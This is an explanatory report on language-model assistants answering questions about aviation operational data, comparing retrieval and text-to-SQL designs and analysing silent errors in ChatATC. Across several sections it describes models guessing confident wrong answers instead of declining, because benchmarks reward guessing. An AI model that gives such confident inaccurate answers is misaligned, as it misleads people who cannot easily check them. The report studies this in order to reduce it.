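# Hallucination and verification in language-model answers about operational data, and the case for non-safety-critical use

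## Operational data, language-model assistants and safety-critical roles

Operational data are the records an organisation makes while running its service. Airlines, air traffic authorities, power plants and factories produce them in bulk, mostly as a by-product of other work, such as when a mechanic logs a repair, a sensor stores a temperature or a control centre sends out a notice of delays. A language model is a program trained on text that produces answers by predicting one piece of text after another. In the last few years, engineers have begun to connect language models to operational data so that staff can ask questions and get answers in ordinary English. However, a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, and the person who asked may have no quick way to tell them apart.

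### Three kinds of record

Aviation has many such records. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, uses a ground delay program to hold flights at their departure airports when their destination cannot accept all its arrivals on time. Under the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, each flight receives an arrival slot, and its departure time is the slot time minus the estimated flying time, so a flight with a slot at 18:00 and two hours to fly should leave at 16:00. An FAA order requires the agency's command center to send an advisory each time it implements, revises or cancels a program. The FAA's *Ground Delay Program* help page explains the advisory's fields, which include the airport, the reason (often an abbreviation, such as WX for weather), the maximum delay and the average delay.

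Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CHATATC*, collected 86,842 of these notices, issued between February 2000 and November 2023. One, for Newark on 18 November 2022, proposed a program because of wind. The program allowed 34 arrivals an hour at first and 38 later, with an average delay of 44 minutes and a maximum of 105.

Maintenance logs are rougher. *LogSyn* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee, 2025) uses 6,169 entries, mostly for Cessna 172 light aircraft. Each entry has one free-text field for the problem and another for the action taken. In one example, the problem is that the rocker cover gaskets on cylinders 2 and 4 are leaking, and the action is "REMOVED & REPLACED GASKETS".

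Operational data also includes incident reports, in which people describe something that went wrong or nearly did. NASA runs a voluntary, confidential system that collects them from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. According to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, it receives more than 10,000 reports each month and has received more than 2.3 million in total.

### Why staff want to ask in plain words

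Nobody can read 2.3 million reports, and most teams can't read even a much smaller number. The FAA describes having experts read thousands of reports as a bottleneck that takes more money and people than it normally gets, in *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024), a paper the United States presented to a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Mechanics have a similar complaint about manuals, which are not operational data but which they also want to get answers from quickly. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time searching the maintenance manual. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which came out of a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, calls the general condition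 "data rich and insight poor".

Abdulhak and colleagues describe a traffic manager, a specialist who plans the flow of flights hours ahead, who sees bad wind in the forecast for New York. It would help to know what other managers did on similar days. The records exist, but to use them the manager would have to decide which parameters matter and filter decades of notices by airport, reason and weather. This is an analyst's job, and the manager is busy planning the day's traffic. It would be much easier to type a request for a summary of past wind programs at Newark, and Abdulhak and colleagues' prototype, ChatATC, takes requests of this kind.

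Ordinary search software helps less than one might expect, partly because the records come in many formats. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) describes message structures from the 1960s in use alongside modern data services, and maintenance records kept as scans of paper documents with handwritten signatures and stamps.

### Two designs

Most of these records are not in a language model's training data. That data probably includes a good deal of public aviation regulation, but the model's knowledge of even that is incomplete. Brooker and Hughes tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and ground operations, and as of June 2026 the best model had answered 82.7% correctly. (Aviation professionals scored around 95% in an informal quiz at a conference, which allows only a rough comparison.) Builders of an assistant therefore have to give the model the records,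 and most do this in one of two ways. To compare them, suppose the traffic manager asks, "How many ground delay programs did wind cause at Newark in November 2022, and what was the longest delay?"

One design uses retrieval, which means searching a store of documents for passages that resemble the question and giving them to the model to answer from. In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) describe the standard version for a collection of FAA incident records, then try to improve on it. Software first splits the records into passages and turns each passage, as well as the question, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It scores every passage by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the question's (the dot product of the two, divided by the product of their lengths), which is near 1 when the texts are about the same thing. The top few passages,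 say five, go to the model with the question. In the Newark case, the model would receive five advisories that mention Newark and wind, count the programs in them, pick out the largest delay and write a sentence.

If Newark had eight such programs that month, at least three of them may never reach the model.

The other design is text-to-SQL: the model turns the plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database runs it. Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL*, tested this on an aircraft maintenance database with one table of repair tickets and another of aircraft layovers. The model receives the question and a description of the tables, with the name, type and meaning of each column. It does not need to see the records themselves. For the Newark question it might write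 something like this, where EWR is the airport's code:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), MAX(max_delay)
FROM advisories
WHERE airport = 'EWR' AND reason = 'WIND'
  AND issued BETWEEN '2022-11-01' AND '2022-11-30';
```

The database checks every row, with no cut-off at five, and returns two numbers, which the model puts into a sentence. The counts are exact for the query, but the query may not match the question the manager had in mind. The command center sends a new advisory for every revision and for the cancellation, and this query counts each one. A single windy day with one program, two revisions and a cancellation would therefore count as four. The query would also miss any advisory whose reason was entered as WX.

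Text-to-SQL also needs columns to query, which free text lacks. Builders can have a model fill in the columns first. Agarwal and colleagues did this with their maintenance entries, sorting each into a category such as seals and gaskets so that users could count gasket failures. Their method agreed with hand-corrected labels about 90% of the time, so roughly one entry in ten is in the wrong category, and even a correct query can return a wrong count.

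### Four kinds of wrong answer

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that its sources do not support. People often use the word for any error a model makes, but it helps to distinguish four cases because they need different checks.

The assistant may invent a record, for example by describing a wind program at Newark on 9 November, with a rate and a maximum delay, when no such advisory exists.

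A language model may misreport a real record, for instance by giving the 44-minute average in the notice of 18 November as the maximum. The FAA's paper to ICAO describes models in actual use that read incident reports and classed aircraft on a runway as "vehicles on the runway", and the people inside them as people on the runway. The FAA also warns that models may make "assumptions" about what a report leaves out. If the writer never mentions air traffic control, a model may still conclude that controllers did or did not notice the problem.

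A language-model assistant may leave out a relevant record, for example when the model receives only five advisories and the longest delay is in the sixth. It may also have all the right records but calculate wrongly, by adding incorrectly or by counting notices as programs.

Invented and misreported records are hallucinations in the strict sense, but the word fits omissions and miscalculations less well. An answer can be faithful to all five advisories the model received and still be wrong about the month if other advisories were left out. It can also faithfully repeat a miscalculated number from the database. A checker who only compares the answer with the material the model received will pass both errors.

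All four can be silent errors, meaning wrong answers that arrive with no error message or other sign that they are wrong. By contrast, the database refuses to run a query with a mistake in its grammar, so the user knows it failed. Sutanto and colleagues count such failures separately from queries that run and return the wrong rows. They also argue for giving partial credit to a query that returns four of the five correct rows, since a model can often write a useful answer from four. That seems fair for a general summary, but a manager who asked for the longest delay would get the wrong answer if it was in the missing row.

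Verification means establishing whether an answer is correct using something other than the model's own output, and the effort it takes varies greatly with the type of error. A manager can catch a misreported delay by opening the advisory the assistant cites, if it cites one. To catch an omission, the manager has to search the whole month again, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. Some of this burden would go away with abstention, where the system declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation's forum thought an explicit "I don't know" may be safer than a misleading answer. Users are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching for information themselves.

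### "Advisory" and "safety-critical"

A common response is to keep such assistants in advisory, non-safety-critical roles. "Advisory" and "non-safety-critical" mean different things, though people often use them together and sometimes treat them as synonyms.

A function is safety-critical if its failure or wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage. IEEE's *Safety Critical* gives much the same definition but adds major environmental harm. A function is non-safety-critical if its failure cannot cause these harms, though it may still be expensive. A system's role is advisory if it informs a person who makes the decision and remains responsible for it, whatever a failure could cause.

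Safety engineers already treat these as separate matters. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020), a circular for operators of rockets and reentry vehicles, bases the criticality of software on how severe the hazard is and how much control the software has over it. The errors it lists for applicants to consider include a wrong, unclear or missing message that leads an operator to a wrong decision. A similar criterion in NASA's *SWE-205*, a handbook page on identifying safety-critical software, is whether the software processes or displays data that people use to make safety-critical decisions.

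Software can be both advisory and safety-critical. A fuel gauge only provides information, but a pilot who believes a wrong reading can run out of fuel. A program that automatically compiles and emails last month's delay statistics is neither advisory, in any useful sense, nor safety-critical. Putting a person between the assistant and the action changes who is responsible, but the action's safety still depends on whether that person can catch the error. The Flight Safety Foundation lists confusion between automated, advisory and human decision-making roles among the risks of these tools.

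### The traffic manager and the controller

Air traffic has two jobs that sound alike to an outsider and sit on different sides of this line, or at least seem to.

The primary purpose of the air traffic control system is to prevent collisions, and a controller's first priority is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts, according to the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the order that US controllers work under. A controller who sees an aircraft too close to terrain or to another aircraft must issue the alert immediately, which leaves no time to check whether a language model's summary was accurate. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely models reproduce what human controllers say, and describes controllers' work as among the most safety-critical in US transport.

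Traffic managers work on a longer timescale. Abdulhak and colleagues note that planning typically begins the day before, at a meeting where managers identify likely constraints, and that managers can revise or cancel a ground delay program if the weather turns out better than forecast. The FAA's *Section 1. General* defines their mission as balancing traffic demand with system capacity, and the measures they impose do not take priority over separating aircraft. Managers also write much of the record that an assistant would later search. The FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* requires traffic management units to log each action with its start and stop times and justification.

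If an assistant understates how long past wind programs at Newark lasted and the manager believes it, the new program may end too early, and more flights may arrive than the airport can handle. Some would circle and others divert, which is expensive and unpleasant, but controllers would still keep them apart. If the assistant overstates the durations, passengers may wait at their departure gates longer than necessary. This is roughly why Abdulhak and colleagues class strategic traffic management as non-safety-critical and would confine their prototype to such settings. Brooker and Hughes likewise limit their proposal to non-safety-critical business operations. The distinction is imperfect, since every extra aircraft in a holding pattern is one more for a controller to separate. Still, a planner has hours to deal with an assistant's error, far longer than the seconds a controller has.

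The roles suitable for these assistants depend on the errors they make, some of which are hard to catch. Making an assistant "advisory only" leaves the decision to a person, but it doesn't address what happens when that person acts on a wrong answer.

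## Why a language model answers when it does not know

Suppose the traffic manager asks a language model for the longest delay in one particular wind program at Newark, without giving it any advisories. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After "The maximum delay was", a number is likely, and 90 is more likely than 7,000 because delays near 90 minutes are common in text about flights. The model can produce a number this way even if the advisory was not in its training data. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) explains that a language model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

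Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and the real date is in autumn. Yet the same kind of model almost never misspells a word. Kalai and colleagues' statistical explanation for the difference is that learning from text leads models to guess at facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward those guesses.

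### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They call the result a base model. They then compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

For the judging task, imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any base model can sort the pile. If there are E plausible falsehoods, count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

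error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to everything it counts as valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

In the delay question, suppose the true maximum is equally likely to be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 200, and the model has no information about which. It gives each number a probability of 1/200. There are 199 false answers, so the cut-off is 1/199. Every number falls below it, so the model counts all 200 as invalid. That is correct for the false ones and wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the answers being judged, so the error rate in judging is 50%. No number passed the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/199, or about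 99.5%, which matches how often a blind guess among 200 numbers is wrong.

The bound only matters if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should remove the gap. A model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids the bound, but it predicts its training text very badly.

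### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues would call birthdays and delay figures arbitrary facts, because no rule lets anyone work out one from the others. They prove that a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

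The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are missing from it, and the model has to guess those. The argument is about these missing facts, not about facts the model saw once and forgot. National capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

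The full bound also subtracts a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the bound in the birthday case from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, the correction is half a point.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which included neither prompts nor the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework defines truth only by the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. This would be a strange standard for operational data, because it would count a mechanic's typing error as a fact and a correct guess about an unseen log entry as a hallucination. The 2025 version separates valid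 statements from errors and includes prompts, but it still assumes error-free training text, a single way of writing each fact, and correct answers that are random and independent of one another. Errors in the training text would probably make hallucination worse.

### Private records and records in the prompt

The bound covers questions of the kind the training text contains, so it gives no error rate for questions about an airline's private maintenance log, which is usually absent from that text. The mechanism still applies, because nothing in the model separates the true log entry from false ones, while the form of an entry is easy to imitate.

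Operational facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. Delays depend on the airport, the season and the weather, so a model can do somewhat better than a blind guess among 200 numbers. But its wrong answers are also close to the right ones, so a manager is less likely to notice them.

Training the model further on the log may not stop it from hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

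When an assistant puts the relevant advisory into the prompt, the model has to find the maximum delay in the text and copy it rather than recall it. Finding and copying text is a pattern a model can learn, so the bound for arbitrary facts doesn't apply. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, as several studies have found, but give reasons why some errors remain.

A model may answer wrongly because it is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the whole word was in the prompt. It receives text as tokens, which hide the letters. A later model that reasons step by step, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out and gets the right answer, 1. Counting delay programs in a stack of notices is a similar task, and a model can get it wrong even with every notice in the prompt.

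A different problem arises when the prompt leaves out context. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error does not cover this case, because the mistake does not show in the question or the answer. The manager who wants a count of programs and receives a count of notices has the same problem.

When retrieval fails to find the answer, the model either guesses or declines, depending on what its later training rewarded.

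### How scoring makes guessing pay

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and reduce false statements. They judge progress largely by benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

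Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away c points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, that is, when p > c/(1 + c).

Most benchmarks set c = 0, which makes the threshold zero. Any answer with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance. With c = 9, the threshold is 9/10. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model should abstain. An answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the model should give it.

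The appropriate c depends on the use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. If a false delay figure does the traffic manager nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the manager wants an assistant that answers only when its confidence is above 90%. Developers who select a model for its accuracy do not reward it for withholding less certain answers.

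OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Selecting by accuracy would favor o4-mini, though it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust. They tried this in February 2026 on four leading models of the time, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. On that evidence, telling those models to answer only when 90% sure would not have made them reliable.

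### Rates in late 2026

Those models are now old, and rates have changed fast. The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark measures what models can recall, so its rates do not transfer directly to an assistant that reads records.

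The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in November 2026, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100. This is the c = 1 rule, under which answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of those responses were wrong answers, not half of all responses.

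Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered 59% of questions correctly, 5% wrongly, and 37% partly or not at all (rounded). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore answered about 22% wrongly and only 10% partly or not at all, for a hallucination rate of around 69%.

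Fable answered the most questions correctly, but it also made more than four times as many errors as Carbon. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score roughly 17 points per 100 questions and Fable about −130. Artificial Analysis did not test them under that penalty, and both might have declined more often if it had. Carbon's behaviour looks much better for a planner who cannot easily check an answer. At the end of October, however, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

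A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In a September 2026 snapshot of the older question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By definition, a rate that low means the model declined or only partly answered nearly every question it did not get right.

When the benchmark began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The best net score rose to 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September. The November 2026 score of 54 is on a harder set, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Much of Google's gain came from its models declining to answer more often. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, which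 works out to about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's accuracy is only about five points higher, on the harder set, but it gives only about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers tracked published weaknesses of language models and found that the newest models almost never invent references, once a notorious fault. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. A hallucination rate from 2024 or 2025 is therefore a poor guide to a model that an airline might install today.

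The incentives have started to change too. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that special hallucination tests had little influence compared with the main leaderboards. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index, and one of its newer indexes uses multiple-choice questions that let the model decline to answer.

Models also give wrong answers to some questions they appear able to answer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam asks easy questions repeatedly and gives credit only if the model is right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the best model did so on 92.4% of the questions. On the remaining 7.6%, a single correct answer would have made the model seem more reliable than it was. Two managers on different shifts could ask the same question and get different answers.

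### What abstaining costs

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable in language models, and they restrict their lower bounds to base models. A program with a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI adds that recognising the limits of a model's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. In its example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

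The reply seems right, but it changes the problem from removing errors to deciding how many questions to leave unanswered. Kalai and colleagues measured this in an experiment in their *Nature* paper. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each of the four models without stating a penalty. They then had each model answer twice and compare its two answers, keeping the first if they agreed and abstaining if they did not. The table gives the percentage of questions before and after this change, calculated from the paper's scores.

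| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

Per 100 questions, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones from GPT-5's output, which most users would accept. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which is a worse result. Some wrong answers from both models passed the check because the model made the same mistake twice. Better methods exist, and newer models start from lower error rates, but Carbon's results are similar, with few wrong answers and more than a third of the questions left without a full answer.

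When the model declines to answer, the traffic manager has to go back to the advisories, but at least knows to do so. The remaining errors are confident wrong answers, which can occur even when the model reads the records correctly. If the set of advisories is incomplete but looks complete, the model is unlikely to decline.

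## Errors in answers written from retrieved records

Abdulhak and colleagues built ChatATC in 2024 as a prototype for traffic managers. They asked it which ground delay program at San Francisco had the highest maximum delay, and it named a program of 16 February 2009, with a maximum of 784 minutes. When they searched the San Francisco notices by hand, they found maximum delays of 1,444 minutes, 11 hours longer. The wrong answer included an advisory number and a date, but no warning that other notices might show a longer delay.

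### What ChatATC got right and wrong

ChatATC ran on GPT-4, and current models read and calculate much better. But assistants still commonly search for records and then write an answer from them, and ChatATC's failures are useful because its builders published them.

The researchers collected 86,842 notices from 146 airports. They first pasted notices directly into the model's prompt, which could hold only a tiny fraction of the collection, so they used the 13 longest by word count. GPT-4 correctly reported the details of a Newark program from these notices. For the larger version, they used Maizey, a University of Michigan tool for building chatbots that draw on a user's own documents. They created one instance each for San Francisco and Newark and gave each the 500 longest notices from its airport.

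The San Francisco instance could find programs by date, arrival rate or cause. When asked for an example of a program due to weather, it returned one for low cloud, with a maximum delay of 64 minutes and an average of 35.8 minutes. It also correctly answered questions about a past program's rate or the reason for it.

Abdulhak and colleagues later added a standing instruction for ChatATC to give the date, start and end times, rate, runway configuration and cause in a bulleted list. Its answers became more consistent, but from then on it could not give exact dates, even though the notices contain them. The researchers do not know why, and suggest trying other file formats or telling the model where in the notice to look.

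They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and found no significant difference in accuracy between 0.2 and 1.2. This is roughly what one would expect, because a temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. If the right number is 1,000 times as likely as its nearest rival at a temperature of 1, it is still about 316 times as likely at 1.2, so a model copying a figure from a notice will nearly always copy the same figure. Temperature also has no effect on which notices the search finds, so no setting would have helped if the notice with 1,444 minutes never reached the model.

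The evidence for all of this consists of examples. Abdulhak and colleagues do not give an error rate or the number of questions they asked, and they list a baseline for evaluating such systems as future work. They also argue that traffic managers seldom ask for the highest or longest value. That may be true, but their example of a useful request is a summary of past wind programs at Newark, and a summary has the same weakness. If the model receives four notices with delays of about 40 minutes, it will describe 40 minutes as typical, even if the notices it did not receive show different delays.

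### Whether ChatATC learned the notices or looked them up

Abdulhak and colleagues write that they used Maizey to "fine-tune" GPT-4, which means training it further and so changing the model itself. The kinds of errors to expect from ChatATC depend on whether it was trained on the notices or looks them up. A model trained on the notices would answer from memory and make the errors of recall that Kalai and colleagues analyse.

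The University of Michigan's documentation describes Maizey as looking up information to answer questions. According to the *ITS AI Release Notes*, Maizey breaks indexed data into chunks and uses a set number of them to answer each prompt. An entry from February 2024, when Abdulhak and colleagues consulted Maizey's documentation, already mentions a "Retrieval QA" option. The *ITS AI Services FAQ* states that the university does not train the models it offers, and the *ITS AI Services Privacy Notice*, which covers Maizey by name, rules out training them on users' data. In *RAGs to Research*, Lin (2024), an intern in the university's IT department, explains that Maizey searches the user's files for relevant information, adds it to the question and sends both to a model such as GPT-4 Turbo.

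ChatATC was therefore almost certainly an unchanged GPT-4 that searched 500 notices. Mistaking this kind of search for training is understandable, since the university's own *Fall 2024 Enhancements to Maizey AI* (2024) describes course tutors as "trained on" teaching materials that Maizey only indexes. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) still describes ChatATC as a fine-tuned agent trained on over 80,000 notices.

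A manager who read that description would reasonably expect each answer to draw on all 80,000 records, but each instance held 500, and each answer drew on a few passages from those. The default in U-M Maizey is four passages, according to the University of Michigan's *Guidance on AI Settings in U-M Maizey*. Abdulhak and colleagues do not give the number for ChatATC.

### From the archive to the answer

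Errors can arise before any search, when someone chooses the records. The 146 airports average about 595 notices each, and San Francisco, a large airport with frequent programs, probably has far more. Taking the 500 longest would then leave out many, possibly including the notice with 1,444 minutes. Abdulhak and colleagues do not report whether that notice was in the set. If it wasn't, ChatATC could not have found it, however the question was worded.

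Loading can also fail without anyone noticing. In February 2025, the University of Michigan fixed two faults in Maizey. One had made it report success when it had indexed nothing, and the other had limited it to 461 documents from Google Drive. Maizey began displaying a warning in January 2026 for files that it skips or only partly indexes.

Next, the software splits the records into passages. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which cuts text at a fixed length, such as 512 tokens, wherever that falls. A research paper's publication year may then land in one passage and its citation count in another, so the system cannot connect them. A delay notice has its airport and date at the top, so a cut below that line would separate the maximum delay from its date. Because Abdulhak and colleagues supplied the notices as combined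 text, the next date in the passage could belong to a different program. When Luo and colleagues replaced whole documents with 512-token passages in their own system, its score fell from 7.27 to 0.40 out of 100.

Two notices that differ only in the delay figure probably have similar embeddings when indexed, since they are about the same thing. Language models also have trouble with numbers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), who work with flight-recorder data, note in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* that models often split multi-digit numbers into fragments and lose information about their size. They convert measurements into descriptions such as "high" and "low" before giving them to a model.

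The ranking step then keeps the passages closest to the question, which may be on the right subject but lack the fact the user wants. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a question about the most cited papers may retrieve text on how to analyse citations. Each such passage takes a place that a useful one could have filled.

Finally, the model may make little use of the retrieved passages when it writes the answer. Lin loaded a set of research papers into Maizey and asked about them, then put the same questions to a university chatbot that had no access to the papers. The answers were nearly identical. Maizey's answers became specific to the papers only after Lin rewrote the instructions and told it to read the papers. An assistant for operational data that failed in this way would answer a question about delays at Newark from general knowledge instead of from the notices.

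### Why similarity search misses a maximum

Similarity search compares the question with one passage at a time, but whether a delay is the highest depends on all the other notices. The question does not mention the highest delay, 1,444 minutes, so the notice containing that figure has no special resemblance to it. Every notice in the San Francisco instance is about San Francisco and nearly all give a maximum delay, so they match the question about equally well and small differences in wording decide the ranking.

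Suppose the search returns 10 of the 500 notices without regard to delay. The chance that they include the notice with the largest delay is 2%. If the search returns only four notices, the chance is 0.8%. To raise it to 90%, the search would have to return 450 of the 500 notices.

The wrong answer will usually look reasonable. If the search picks k notices out of N in this way, the longest delay among them ranks, on average, at position

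(N + 1)/(k + 1)

in the full list. For 10 out of 500 that is about 46th, which is longer than 90% of the delays in the collection. A manager with no other information would have little reason to doubt it. (784 minutes is 13 hours, which certainly sounds like a record.)

Real searches aren't random, and a notice about an exceptionally bad day may contain words like "extensive" that bring it closer to a question about the highest delay. The odds could be better than 2%, but a builder can't know how much better without checking against the full list. Sorting the notices by delay in a database avoids the problem if the query is correct.

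### Counts, rankings and averages

Newer tests show the same weakness with stronger models. For *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025), Koshorek, Granot and colleagues made 350 web pages for imaginary hotels and wrote 193 questions that each need information from many pages. They also wrote questions about 22 Wikipedia articles on football World Cups. They used o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, for most of the tests. One setup gave it the 40 passages most similar to the question, and another gave it as much of the collection as it could read at once. They also tested OpenAI's system for answering from files, which can search several times before it answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as judged by another model.

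| What the model received | Hotels | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 most similar passages | 33 | 68 |
| Results of repeated searches (OpenAI's system) | 18 | 57 |
| As much of the collection as fitted | 47 | 44 |
| No documents | 5 | 71 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from what the model already knew, as the bottom row shows. It knew a lot about World Cups and did slightly better with no documents than with 40 passages, but it could not know anything about imaginary hotels. It could not know an airline's own records either, so the hotel column is the better guide. In that column, retrieval gave the right answer only a third of the time.

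Repeated searching had the lowest score of the three methods that used documents. Koshorek and colleagues point out that the model has no basis for deciding when to stop. After several searches, it has many relevant pages but no indication of how many more there are.

In one of their examples, the reasoning looked sound but the answer was wrong. Asked for the average number of goals per World Cup, the model with 40 passages added up the goals from the tournaments in those passages and divided by the number of tournaments, which gave 133.8. The arithmetic was correct, but the passages covered only 13 of the 22 tournaments, and the true average is 123.64. A football fan would notice that 13 is too few, particularly since the answer stated the number, but a manager who asks for the average delay in past wind programs wouldn't know how many programs to expect.

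Luo and colleagues tested language models on counting, sorting, finding the largest or smallest, and listing the top few, using more than 2,000 real résumés. The best existing method scored 1.51 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The same methods scored up to 41 on ordinary questions that need only a few documents. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The scores are not much use for judging a system in late 2026, but the reason for the low ones is more relevant. The search returned 20 documents, and 43% of the questions needed more than 20. Luo and colleagues had also removed any question that needed more than 50, while a question about two decades of delay programs may need hundreds.

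The paper's own system adds a filter for irrelevant documents and separate software for counting and sorting. It raised the average score to 6.63, mostly through better sorting, but still scored close to zero on counting. Even a program that counts exactly will give the wrong total if the set it receives is incomplete.

Even a modest number of correct items can exceed the number of passages a system usually retrieves. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) uses a benchmark built on 45 research papers, in which 165 of the 362 questions have more than five correct items. A system that gives the model five passages, with one item in each, can't answer any of those 165 questions in full.

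### Giving the model every record

If the model makes errors because it is given too few records, one could give it all of them. This was impossible for Abdulhak and colleagues but is easier now. The University of Michigan's FAQ lists a model that can take in a million tokens at once. If a delay notice has about 400 tokens, the 500 notices in a ChatATC instance would total 200,000 tokens and fit easily, but the whole archive of 86,842 notices would total about 35 million tokens and exceed the limit.

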